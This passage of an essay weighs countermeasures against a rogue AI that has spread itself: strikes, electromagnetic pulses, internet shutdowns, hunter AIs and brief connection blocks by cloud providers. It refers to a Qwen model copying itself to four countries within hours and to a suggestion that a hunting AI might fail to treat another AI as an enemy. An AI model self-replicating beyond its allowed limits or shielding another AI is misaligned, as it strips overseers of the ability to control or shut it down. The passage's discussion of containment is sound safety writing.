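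A military strike needs a known location, and the Qwen chain put four copies in four countries in an afternoon. Bombing a data centre would also destroy everything else its customers kept there, and bombing one in another country without its consent is an act of war. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere would reach more machines, because its electromagnetic pulse can damage electronics over a wide area. An American test over the Pacific in 1962 put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, and damaged satellites. A pulse strong enough to disable a country's computers would probably also disable its power grid, and might kill far more people than the software had.

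In a 2025 paper for RAND, an American research institute, Michael Vermeer examined such a pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialized AI that would hunt the rogue one. He thought all three were risky and might not work. Boudry also puts his hope in the third, which would do less damage than the other two. But the hunting AI would have to recognize the rogue AI as an enemy, and METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that it might not.

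Someone has to decide that the threat justifies the damage from any of these measures, probably while the evidence is still unclear. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff knew which test was responsible and could have stopped it by accepting a delay, but they decided not to. A minister deciding whether to switch off a country's internet would know less and have far more to lose by being wrong.

Agreeing on small, reversible steps beforehand would make the decision easier, as with the stock exchange's five-second pause. For example, cloud companies could block a suspicious customer's new outgoing connections for an hour while an engineer investigates. This would inconvenience an honest customer, but an hour is longer than the Qwen model took to copy itself.
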